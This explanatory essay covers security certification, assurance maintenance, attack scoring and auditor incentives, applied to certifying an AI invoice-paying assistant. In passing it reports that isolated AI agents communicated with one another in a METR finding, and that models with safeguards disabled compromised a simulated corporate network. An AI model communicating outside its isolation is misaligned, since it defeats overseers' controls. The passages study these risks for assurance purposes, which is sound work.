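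Few products have faced a tougher examination than the INTEGRITY-178B separation kernel. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the vendor's automated tests exercised every instruction and every branch in the code, and the laboratory reran them all. An NSA team then attacked the kernel with its own tools and concluded that it could withstand highly capable attackers. The protection profile used for the evaluation contained so many special requirements that the product technically satisfied no assurance level. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in a database of certificates, nevertheless lists it at EAL6+.

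The certification applied to one version of the software on one model of circuit board. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2008) excluded device drivers from the evaluation, so anyone who needed a driver had to supply it. It also assumed that nobody could tamper with the interface through which engineers load the software.

Other assumptions concerned the people and programs around the kernel. A trained and trustworthy person had to write the configuration file that sets which programs may exchange data. The programs had to be trustworthy enough not to exploit covert channels, which are indirect ways of signalling, such as varying how long a program keeps the processor busy. NIAP noted that the kernel could close most of these channels and narrow the rest, with some loss of speed. Customers who needed a precise limit on these channels had to contract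 with the vendor for further analysis.

An engineer might run the email assistant's model in one compartment of such a kernel and a program with Internet access in another. Because the model reads confidential mail, somebody would have to vouch for the model to satisfy the assumption about covert channels. Evaluators cannot yet vouch for a trained model.

The NSA knew that a good kernel could not make up for a bad system design. Its *IA Guidance Executive Summary* of January 2009 described four scenarios for embedded systems built on an evaluated kernel. For three of them, it gave engineers guidance they could adapt. It told them to redesign the system in the fourth, because no reasonable guidance would protect it well enough against the threat.

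The agency withdrew the profile in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with maintaining assurance, scalability, cost and complexity on complex commodity platforms. The agency also stated that conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system containing the product would protect national security information. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the NSA still considered separation kernels a sound design choice and advised companies to keep consulting the profile. The agency stopped certifying operating systems to concentrate on the evidence for a whole system in its context.

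John Rushby, the computer scientist who introduced the separation kernel in 1981, had also worked on this problem. In *Compositional Assurance for MILS*, he called security "a system property", whereas the existing profiles covered components. He wanted compositional assurance, in which engineers build the argument for the whole system from evidence about its parts. This is harder than collecting certificates for the parts, because engineers also have to show that each part meets the others' assumptions.

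Nine years after the withdrawal, a spokesman for SYSGO, a German rival of Green Hills, told Aviation Today that to his knowledge nobody had maintained certificates under the profile since 2011, so any flaws discovered later remained in the certified versions. Green Hills' marketing director conceded that this was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. He said that nobody had ever published a vulnerability in the kernel, and that customers received newer versions with security evidence of the same standard. This is a reasonable defence of the kernel, but it means that customers were relying on work the vendor had done since the evaluation, which the certificate did not cover.

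### Chips beneath other products

Many certified products contain other certified products. To find out how many, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the identifiers of other certificates and found 2,712 references. They classified 400 of these by hand, separating products that reuse a certified component from those that only replace an older version, and used some of the 400 to train a program to classify the rest. The program was correct about 90% of the time.

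About 62% of smartcards reuse a certified component, but only 3% of products unrelated to smartcards do. A smartcard has an application running on an operating system, which runs on a chip, and a different company may make each layer. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory that examines an upper layer accepts the existing results for the chip and checks that the new layer uses the chip as prescribed. This saves money and leaves a record of which products contain which chips, so when somebody finds a flaw, analysts can trace which products it may affect.

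The same arrangement makes many products depend on a few chips. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components were part of 23% of all smartcards with a valid certificate. The component with the most dependants was an Infineon chip whose library had the ROCA flaw, and 77 other certified products relied on it directly or indirectly.

To estimate how far a critical flaw would spread, Janovsky and colleagues took groups of at least ten linked products and read every reference that led to the most widely used component in each group. They left out the largest group, which had 707 products, because it was too big to read by hand. In 69% of the 245 references they read, the later product used the whole component rather than, for example, sharing some code with it. On average, a flaw in a group's most widely used component could reach about 70% of the group. Because a product may never call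 the flawed function, the 70% measures how many products would need checking, not how many an attacker could break.

Evaluators examine the most widely used chips somewhat more deeply. The correlation between a product's assurance level and the number of products that depend on it was 0.23. This is sensible, but evaluators missed the ROCA vulnerability even when they examined chips deeply.

A component's certificate also ages while vendors are still building new products with the component. The German and Dutch schemes require a new assessment of the oldest certificate in a stack every 18 months. When Janovsky and colleagues checked smartcards, they found that 1% of references in the Dutch scheme, 19% in the French and 23% in the German were to certificates older than that, although some reassessments may be unpublished. Fourteen products used a component whose certificate was already archived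 when their own was issued. One was a device that connects German medical practices to the national health network, whose latest versions were certified almost three years after the certificate of the smartcard inside was archived. The researchers could not tell whether the vendor had failed to update the paperwork or the laboratory had overlooked the card's status.

### Right about the part and wrong about the whole

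Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone treats an auditor's accurate finding about one part of an AI company as a finding about the whole company. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. AI companies run many versions of their models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broad permissions. The email assistant's vendor might obtain a certificate for the public version while its own accounts department uses a version without a daily limit.

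Configuration drift happens when a model's weights stay the same but the system around them changes. The vendor might relax a filter, connect a new source of documents, or save money by sending nighttime requests to a cheaper model. In that last case, evaluators who tested only during the day would not have tested the system that people use at night.

Safe components can also form an unsafe assembly, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software chains its answers together. The three agents that leaked the job applicants' data had each followed their own rules. Isolation between agents can also fail. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. But combining components can also make a system safer, as when strong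 controls contain a model with worrying tendencies.

A boundary mismatch arises when a company protects its product well but its trade secrets badly. For example, an AI assistant's public interface may have passwords, rate limits and monitoring, while a copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded research server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the vendor's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

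They conclude that auditors should examine companies as a whole. That makes sense for a regulator worried about what a frontier developer might do with an unreleased model. A company that buys one email assistant mainly needs to know whether the assistant it uses matches the one the laboratory examined. The vendor's internal tools matter only if they can reach the buyer's data or money.

### Keeping a certificate up to date

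A certificate covers a specific version of a product, so each updated version is initially uncertified. The Common Criteria address this with a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an analysis of its changes and their effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it publishes a maintenance report and extends the certificate to the new version. After a major change, a laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, though it can reuse some of its earlier work.

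It is not obvious which changes count as minor. According to sec-certs, the US scheme extended the INTEGRITY-178B certificate in July 2009 to a different version of the software, running on a different board with a different processor. Yet in January 2011 it issued a separate certificate for version 4.2 on the original board. The profile required vendors to have a plan for maintaining the rating, and such a plan can allow a change that looks large to an outsider. Even with these plans, assurance maintenance was one of the difficulties that led the NSA to withdraw the profile.

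Security patches put customers in an awkward position. If they install the patch, they no longer run the certified version, and if they don't, they keep a known flaw. The EU's 2024 regulation on EUCC tries to solve this by letting vendors have their patching procedure evaluated along with the product. What happens next depends on the patch:

- If it affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
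- If it makes a minor change that the vendor described in advance, the laboratory reviews it.
- If it repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor may release it at once while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

Other major changes have to go through a review of the certificate.

The regulation also requires vendors who learn of a possible vulnerability to analyse its effect on the certified product, including how difficult an attack would be, and to report to the certification body if the product may no longer conform. If other certified products contain theirs, they must warn the holders of those certificates. Such warnings are the right remedy for a flaw in a widely used chip, since the maker of a passport or bank card may have no other way of learning about it in time.

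A vendor can keep a certificate valid without making the product safer. Janovsky and colleagues found cases in which vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw. This may be the only honest option for a chip that can't be updated, and the new certificate is accurate. But the customer's chip still has the flawed function, and somebody has to notice that the certificate no longer covers it.

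The records can also be out of date. After one vulnerability was discovered, four certificates were archived together, and new certificates that reused their evaluation results soon followed. The certificate for a passport application certified later still listed the compromised components, but its security target did not. The vulnerability may have become public after the laboratory finished its work and before the scheme issued the certificate.

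### When the product changes every week

AI systems change much faster than smartcards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In 2019, people in the US scheme described an average evaluation cycle of a year. If the assistant's evaluation took that long and its vendor released an update every week, customers would be using the fifty-third version by the time the laboratory finished evaluating the first.

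But not every update affects every claim. The table shows whether some hypothetical changes would affect the payment guarantee and the test results on contract summaries.

| Change | Guarantee about payments | Evidence about contract summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the trained model | Still holds, if the new model has no new connections | Needs new tests |
| The vendor rewrites the model's standing instructions | Still holds | Needs new tests |
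| The vendor adds a tool for repaying staff expenses | Fails if the tool can reach the bank by another route | May need new tests |
| The company raises the daily limit to 50,000 euros | Still holds, but allows ten times the loss | Unaffected |
| The vendor patches the payment program | Unsupported until somebody checks the new code | Unaffected |

A considerable advantage of certifying architecture is that the vendor can replace the model as often as it likes without affecting the guarantee about payments. However, it has to test the model's behaviour again each time. Testing against a limit of one misleading summary in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials, so a vendor that replaces its model every month needs almost 36,000 a year.

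Full re-evaluation would suit the payment program, which has a few hundred lines of code and rarely needs to change, but results for the model or its instructions would arrive too late to be useful.

For those parts, a certifier could approve certain changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for fractures in X-rays could retrain it on images from a new scanner if the software still passes the agreed tests.

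The assistant's vendor could have a similar plan that lets it replace the model if the new one passes all 2,995 trials and gains no tools. Such a plan would work less well for the assistant than for the X-ray software, which only looks for fractures that are either there or not. The assistant does many things, and emergent misalignment could affect any of them after retraining. The plan would include tests only for the changes the vendor had foreseen.

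Repeated testing also makes a bad model more likely to pass. A model that produces a misleading summary once in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995 trials. If the vendor adjusts the model without improving it and runs new trials on each version, the chance that at least one of twelve versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or set a stricter test after each failure, and the vendor has to report the failures.

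Brundage and colleagues prefer continuous monitoring. Each finding would list the conditions under which it is valid and would lapse automatically when any of them no longer held. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, and would review the system after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor what changes fastest, such as the system's configuration.

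Much of this is straightforward for the payment guarantee. Every hour, a monitor could compare a digital fingerprint of the payment program with that of the certified version and check which components hold bank credentials. It would raise an alarm if the company connected a second bank account that the assistant could use without going through the program. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay before a check finds it is half the time between checks, which is six months for annual inspections and half an hour for hourly ones.

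The monitor needs access to the customer's systems as well as the vendor's, and some customers will refuse. Monitoring a rented model would also be difficult, since the supplier may change the weights without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could use statistical signatures of a model's outputs to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. If the signature changed, auditors would know they need to test again, but not whether the new model is better or worse. Monitoring shortens the time during which a certificate is wrong, but someone still has to evaluate the system when a condition fails.

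### How evaluators score an attack

The certified system can also become less safe without any change to it or its surroundings. Each assurance level requires a product to withstand attackers of a certain strength, and laboratories measure that strength by adding up points for what an attacker would need to succeed. Version 3.1 of the official evaluation methodology has a general table of these points, and smartcard evaluators use a more specialised one.

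| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
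| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited or unnecessary, 1 if easy, 4 if moderately hard, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 if bespoke and of several kinds |

An attack that scores 9 or less requires only a basic attacker. Scores from 10 to 13 require an enhanced-basic one, from 14 to 19 a moderate one and from 20 to 24 a high one. Scores above 24 are rated beyond high.

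At EAL4 a product must withstand enhanced-basic attackers, so it fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores 13 or less. If the easiest attack scores 14, the laboratory records a residual vulnerability, and the product can receive its certificate with the flaw still in it. The rule is reasonable, because no product could resist attackers with unlimited resources, but it makes the result depend on how scarce time, skill and equipment are.

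Suppose the assistant's payment program has a flaw that lets a carefully malformed request get past the supplier list. Using an ordinary computer, an expert with the vendor's restricted technical manual would need about a month to construct the request and a few hours with an installed copy of the program to test it.

Now suppose the attacker is a layman using an AI model that has the necessary skill. Evaluators would have to classify the model as equipment. It counts as standard if anybody can use it, but they might call it specialised if the attacker has to find a version without safeguards. The table keeps the time at a month in all three cases to isolate the effect of expertise.

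| | Human expert | Layman with a widely available model | Layman with a hard-to-get model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| Attacker required | Moderate | Basic | Enhanced-basic |
| Result at EAL4 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The payment program is the same in each column. If the model also cuts the time to a day, the layman's two totals fall to 4 and 8, and a basic attacker is enough in both cases.

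The example starts at the lowest passing score, which makes the effect look as large as possible. Getting expertise from an AI model removes at most 8 points, so an attack that originally scored 33 or more stays beyond high. Saving time can remove up to 19 more. The points for access and special equipment are harder to eliminate. EUCLEAK, for example, still requires physical access to the device, however good the AI model's advice is.

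### Evidence from a simulated network

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI can now supply this kind of expertise. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network in which models try to carry out an attack from start to finish. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. The newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it.

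Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. On the official scale, such an attack would score no points for expertise or time.

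The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The points for access could therefore be higher in a real case. The result is good evidence for lowering the scores for expertise and time when evaluators assess software that an attacker can reach over a network. It is not evidence about chips, because the range tested attacks on a computer network, which are very different from measuring a smartcard's emissions.

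OpenAI's safeguards will not stop attackers who can run an equally capable model themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether they will match the most recent advances. An EU certificate can last five years, so even if open-weight models took two years to catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra, a certificate issued today could remain valid for another three.

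Evaluators can use the same models to look for flaws before criminals do, and vendors can use them to write patches. This helps new products most, because someone has to reopen the evaluations of older ones. The EU rules already allow reassessment of an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed. Schemes could start with the residual vulnerabilities that laboratories have on file, which are known flaws that passed only because exploiting them seemed too hard. Rescoring these flaws would take far less work than evaluating the products again.

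A proof that the payment program lets no request get past the supplier list would not need rescoring, because it applies whether the attacker is a layman, an expert or an AI model. A stronger attacker could succeed only by breaking one of the proof's assumptions.

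## Who pays the evaluators and how companies respond

A buyer who cannot check a proof or a test result has to trust the people who say they checked it. Whether those people checked properly and reported truthfully depends partly on who chooses and pays them, which under the Common Criteria is the vendor.

### What paperwork compliance means

Paperwork compliance produces evidence of conformance without changing the risk. Suppose the vendor of the invoice-paying assistant has to show that somebody reviews the payment log every week. If an employee reads the log and follows up on odd payments, the signed review sheets are evidence of a useful check. If the employee signs all 52 sheets in December without opening the log, the vendor has the same evidence, but its customers are no safer. The same is true if an honest employee reads the log every week but doesn't know what a suspicious payment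 looks like.

Documentation can lower the risk, for example when a design document helps an evaluator notice that the payment program can handle two requests at once.

In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson discusses infusion pumps, which hospitals use to give patients drugs through a vein. Nurses sometimes enter the wrong dose because pumps differ in how they work. He shows two pumps, both named BodyGuard 545, on which a nurse raises the dose by pressing 2 on one and 5 on the other. He writes that vendors commonly sell different devices as the same model to keep down the cost of compliance. The FDA spends about half a day of engineering time on each device and reviews only documents. By comparison, Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops. One pump's display also breaks a rule that litres must be written with a capital L so that the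 letter isn't misread as a 1, which anyone holding the pump could have noticed within a minute.

Anderson is just as critical of ISO 27001, a standard for how organisations manage information security. Its auditors have to rely on what a company tells them, and he writes that almost all large breaches happen at certified companies. His point about auditors is fair, but the one about breaches is weaker. Large companies usually have the certificate, so most large breaches would happen at certified companies even if certification helped.

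### Choosing a laboratory

When the European ITSEC criteria let vendors arrange their own evaluations, vendors began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Governments license these laboratories and could in theory withdraw the licence of one that cut corners. Anderson writes that no laboratory lost its licence this way under ITSEC. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that they knew of no case under the Common Criteria either, regardless of how many flaws people later found in products a laboratory had passed.

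Letting vendors shop for a laboratory can do harm even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 products have a serious flaw, but that three laboratories reject 90%, 60% and 30% of the flawed products they examine. Each also rejects 5% of the sound ones. If the scheme divides the products equally and at random among the laboratories, about 15% of certified products are flawed, as in the earlier calculation with one laboratory. If every vendor goes to the most lenient laboratory, 210 flawed products pass along with 665 sound ones, and the share rises to 24%. The two stricter laboratories also lose all their customers, which gives them a reason to lower their standards.

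Anderson draws on an economic model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a product's owner picks a certifier, the certifier may demand changes, and users then decide whether to buy. In most cases the owner gets a single endorsement and resists improving the product. Competition among certifiers raises standards only in special circumstances, such as when campaign groups compete to certify products as sustainable and care more about the users than about the companies that apply.

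Because countries recognise one another's certificates, vendors can also choose a laboratory abroad. According to Anderson, people in the business consider Germany almost impossibly difficult and the Netherlands moderate, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary, though the difference could partly reflect wages. Anderson adds that nobody inside the system can say publicly that some countries are more lenient without causing a diplomatic incident. That would explain why he names no sources, but it also makes the charge hard to check.

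Anderson and Fuloria give a more specific case. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result, with some harm to road safety, rather than challenge it and undermine confidence in its own laboratories.

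### Certificates as a defence in court

Some buyers benefit from lenient laboratories. Suppose a bank uses certified equipment and a fraudster robs one of its customers. If the customer sues, the bank can cite the certificate as evidence that it followed industry standards and so was not negligent. Anderson therefore calls the certifier a "liability shield" rather than a technical authority. The customer bears the loss but did not choose the equipment or the laboratory. The vendor does only what it must to satisfy the laboratory, and the bank has little reason to ask for more.

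A bookkeeping firm that pays its clients' invoices with a certified AI assistant would be in the bank's position. Courts have good reason to give a company some credit for buying certified products, since otherwise careful companies would gain nothing by buying them. But a certificate from a lenient laboratory may protect the company just as well as one from a strict laboratory.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

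The best evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from outside computing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and send the results to the regulator. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The rules included safeguards. An audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

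Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000, often less than the measurements cost.
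- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system to check how honest the auditors had been. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% just within it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

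The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. But some false reports continued. Auditors under the new system reported that 39% of factories were just within the limit for particles, while the engineers' readings put 14% there.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed factories' behaviour where the regulator acted on them. The regulator cut off the utilities of factories far above the limit, or threatened to close them, but seldom did either to those slightly above it.

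The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without doing accurate work if nobody checked it, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

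Security certification has the same conflict of interest, but the effect may not be as large or as small as it was in Gujarat. Auditors there were often paid so little that they probably skipped the measurements, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory charges far more and must submit its work to a certification scheme for review. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a search for unknown flaws.

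### Websites with a privacy seal

A lenient certifier may also attract untrustworthy applicants. The best-known example is TRUSTe, a company that websites paid for a privacy seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe members with non-members among about half a million of the most visited websites. It measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, whose software signed up for mailing lists to count the junk mail and installed downloads to look for spyware.

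Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it, but 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held this one, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

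This is worse than a test that misses flaws, which would leave certified products no worse than the rest. Sites that planned to abuse their visitors seem to have had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and it told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications. It had revoked two seals in ten years, and it had not required a member to make a change in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

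TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. If so, the seal probably improved some sites, but certified sites can still be worse than average if enough bad sites apply. A stronger reply would have been that TRUSTe's rules did not limit junk mail or unwanted software, so many of the sites Edelman counted as untrustworthy may have met every rule. In that case, both the requirements premise and the evaluator premise failed.

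BBBOnLine, a stricter rival run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It admitted only companies with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and just 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the advantage could be due to chance. Its strictness also made the seal less popular. The checks were slow, BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy seals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

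### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

Shops that take card payments must meet the card industry's security standard, and most must pass a remote scan by a company they choose and pay. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could detect. They ordered scans like any other customer, fixed only what each scanning company required, and repeated the process until the shop passed.

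| Scanner | Price per year | On the industry's approved list | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (same technology) | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it was still sending customers' login details without encryption, and none found either of the flaws that let an attacker type database commands into a login form. The $250 service left fewer flaws in place than the $2,995 one.

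Some of these failures show a lack of skill rather than leniency, because a scanner cannot report a flaw it does not find. But several scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet and passed the shop anyway, although the industry's guidelines treat an exposed database as an automatic failure. The approved scanners did somewhat better than the others, so oversight may help. To be approved, they had passed a trial on a test site supervised by the industry's council, but this evidently did not ensure that they would catch the same kinds of flaw in an ordinary customer's shop.

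Rahaman and colleagues then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own, less intrusive tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes a regulator hands part of an evaluation to the manufacturer. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its engineers were doing much of the safety evaluation that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had once done itself. Anderson argues that the FAA had come to see its role as supporting Boeing, by then the only American maker of large airliners.

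The new model needed larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward. Regulators would have treated a redesigned airframe as a new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to certify. The engines' position made the aircraft harder to control at high speeds, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow, although ground crews and birds often damage such sensors. When the sensor was wrong, the pilots might have to pull on the controls with about 50 kilograms of force to stay level. Boeing did not anticipate in its safety analysis that MCAS could activate by mistake, and it did not mention the software in the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

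An independent evaluator might have missed the fault too, so the case doesn't prove that delegation caused the crashes. It does show that the risk of losing money is not enough to ensure that a manufacturer builds safely. Boeing lost $18.7 billion in sales by March 2020, far more than a second sensor would have cost, but the savings from omitting the sensor came first and the losses were uncertain. In response to the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of checking each finished aircraft.

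### The accusations against Delve

Software can now produce compliance documents faster than anyone can check them. Delve is a startup that sells such software. In March 2026 a whistleblower accused it of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The accusations concerned ISO 27001, an information security standard, and SOC 2, an audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data.

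Corporate Compliance Insights reported that a group of anonymous former Delve customers examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and said that 493 were nearly identical, with the same paragraphs and grammatical errors and only the company's name and logo changed. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) recorded that Delve denied fabricating reports and that its chief executive called the allegations misleading. Similar wording alone would prove little, because compliance software works from templates and many startups use the same cloud services. Identical findings for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain.

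If the accusations are true, the reports show compliance only on paper, since the customers' systems could be in any condition. IANS warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may themselves face legal claims and regulators.

### Where certification has fared better

Certification has a better record where the party that bears the loss controls the evaluation. American insurers, alarmed by fires from electric light bulbs, set up the testing laboratory that became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894. Insurers pay for many of the fires and burglaries that bad products allow, so they have reason to want honest tests. But such laboratories earn much of their income from testing fees and can be slow to update their standards. According to Anderson and Fuloria, American standards for high-security locks required resistance to picking but not to "bumping", in which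 a burglar strikes a specially cut key to free the lock's pins.

Anderson and Fuloria expected certification to work better for industrial control systems than for bank cards, because the owner of a power station or refinery pays for any damage and knows the equipment well. Shell, for instance, had agreed to push for one private certificate in its purchasing requirements. This was a forecast, and a maker of control systems funded Fuloria's research.

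European smartcards are the best example within the Common Criteria. Vendors pay the laboratories, but Anderson writes that an informal cartel of national intelligence agencies, working through SOG-IS, kept the evaluations honest for a while. A few agencies that knew one another's work could more easily refuse to tolerate a lax member than a worldwide arrangement could. The laboratories still missed the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities, though probably not through dishonesty.

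A strict scheme can also protect established vendors from competition. Anderson estimates that a startup selling secure hardware for cryptographic keys would need several million euros and several years to get certified. He says smartcard makers have pressed laboratories to require that developers work on networks cut off from the internet, which seriously burdens rivals who use cloud services. Buyers may then get honest certificates but have fewer products to choose from and pay higher prices.

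### What would keep evaluators honest

Random assignment and payment from a common fund have the best evidence behind them, which comes from the Gujarat study. A certification scheme could collect a fee from each vendor and assign a laboratory at random from those with the right skills. Vendors could then no longer reward leniency or take their business away from a strict laboratory. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package of reforms costs about $1,300 extra per factory and brings benefits of about $7,300, but they call these estimates tentative.

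Repeat checks need to be frequent enough to deter cheating. Suppose a laboratory skips the evaluation for five of the certificates it issues in a year, and a repeat check always exposes this. If the authority checks each certificate with a probability of 4%, the minimum share under the EU scheme, its chance of catching the laboratory that year is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The authority could lower the cost by repeating only a few of the tests behind each certificate it checks.

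Publishing reports lets outsiders do some of the checking. Outsiders could not compare the Delve reports until they leaked, and the British card terminals were approved based on a secret report. Some scanning companies forbid customers to publish test results, so Rahaman and colleagues had to leave out the scanners' names. As a result, shopkeepers cannot use the findings to choose a better scanner. Card companies could refuse to approve scanners with such terms. Edelman suggests that regulators also publish complaints about certified websites, as the US government does for airlines. None of these studies measured how much publication improves evaluators' work, but publishing costs little.

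Authorities also have to use their power to withdraw certificates and licences. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors before the trial, but 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance, so an unused power deters few people. Insurers' laboratories in Germany have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. American laboratories seem reluctant to do so, and Anderson thinks this may be because they fear lawsuits.

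That fear complicates another of Edelman's proposals, to make certifiers liable for negligence. Letting injured customers sue a certifier for approving a bad product gives it a reason to be strict, but it also has a reason to do nothing if vendors can sue it for withdrawing approval. A law would have to allow the customers' suits while protecting certifiers from vendors' suits over honest withdrawals.

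Another safeguard is to use reviewers who gain by finding flaws. Anderson cites NASA, which paid contractors a bonus for every bug they found in the code for crewed space flights, and Sandia National Laboratories and the NSA, which competed to find flaws in each other's designs for nuclear command and control. He regards reviews by people who want a system to pass as essentially useless by comparison. His examples have no control groups. A bonus for every bug also encourages people to report trivial ones, so a scheme should pay more for serious flaws.

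### Evaluators of AI systems

An AI developer can influence its evaluators in more ways than a firewall maker can. Few people have the skill to examine a frontier model, and many of them have worked for one of the developers or hope to. The developer also decides how much access to give, so an evaluator who writes a critical report may get less access to the next model, even if somebody else chose and paid for the evaluation. The EU's AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments, and in those cases there is no outside evaluator whose incentives could be reformed.

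The remedies suit some parts of a system better than others, as the invoice-paying assistant shows.

| Remedy | Small payment program | Trained model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Many laboratories can review a few hundred lines of code. | Few can do the work, and some may have ties to the developer. |
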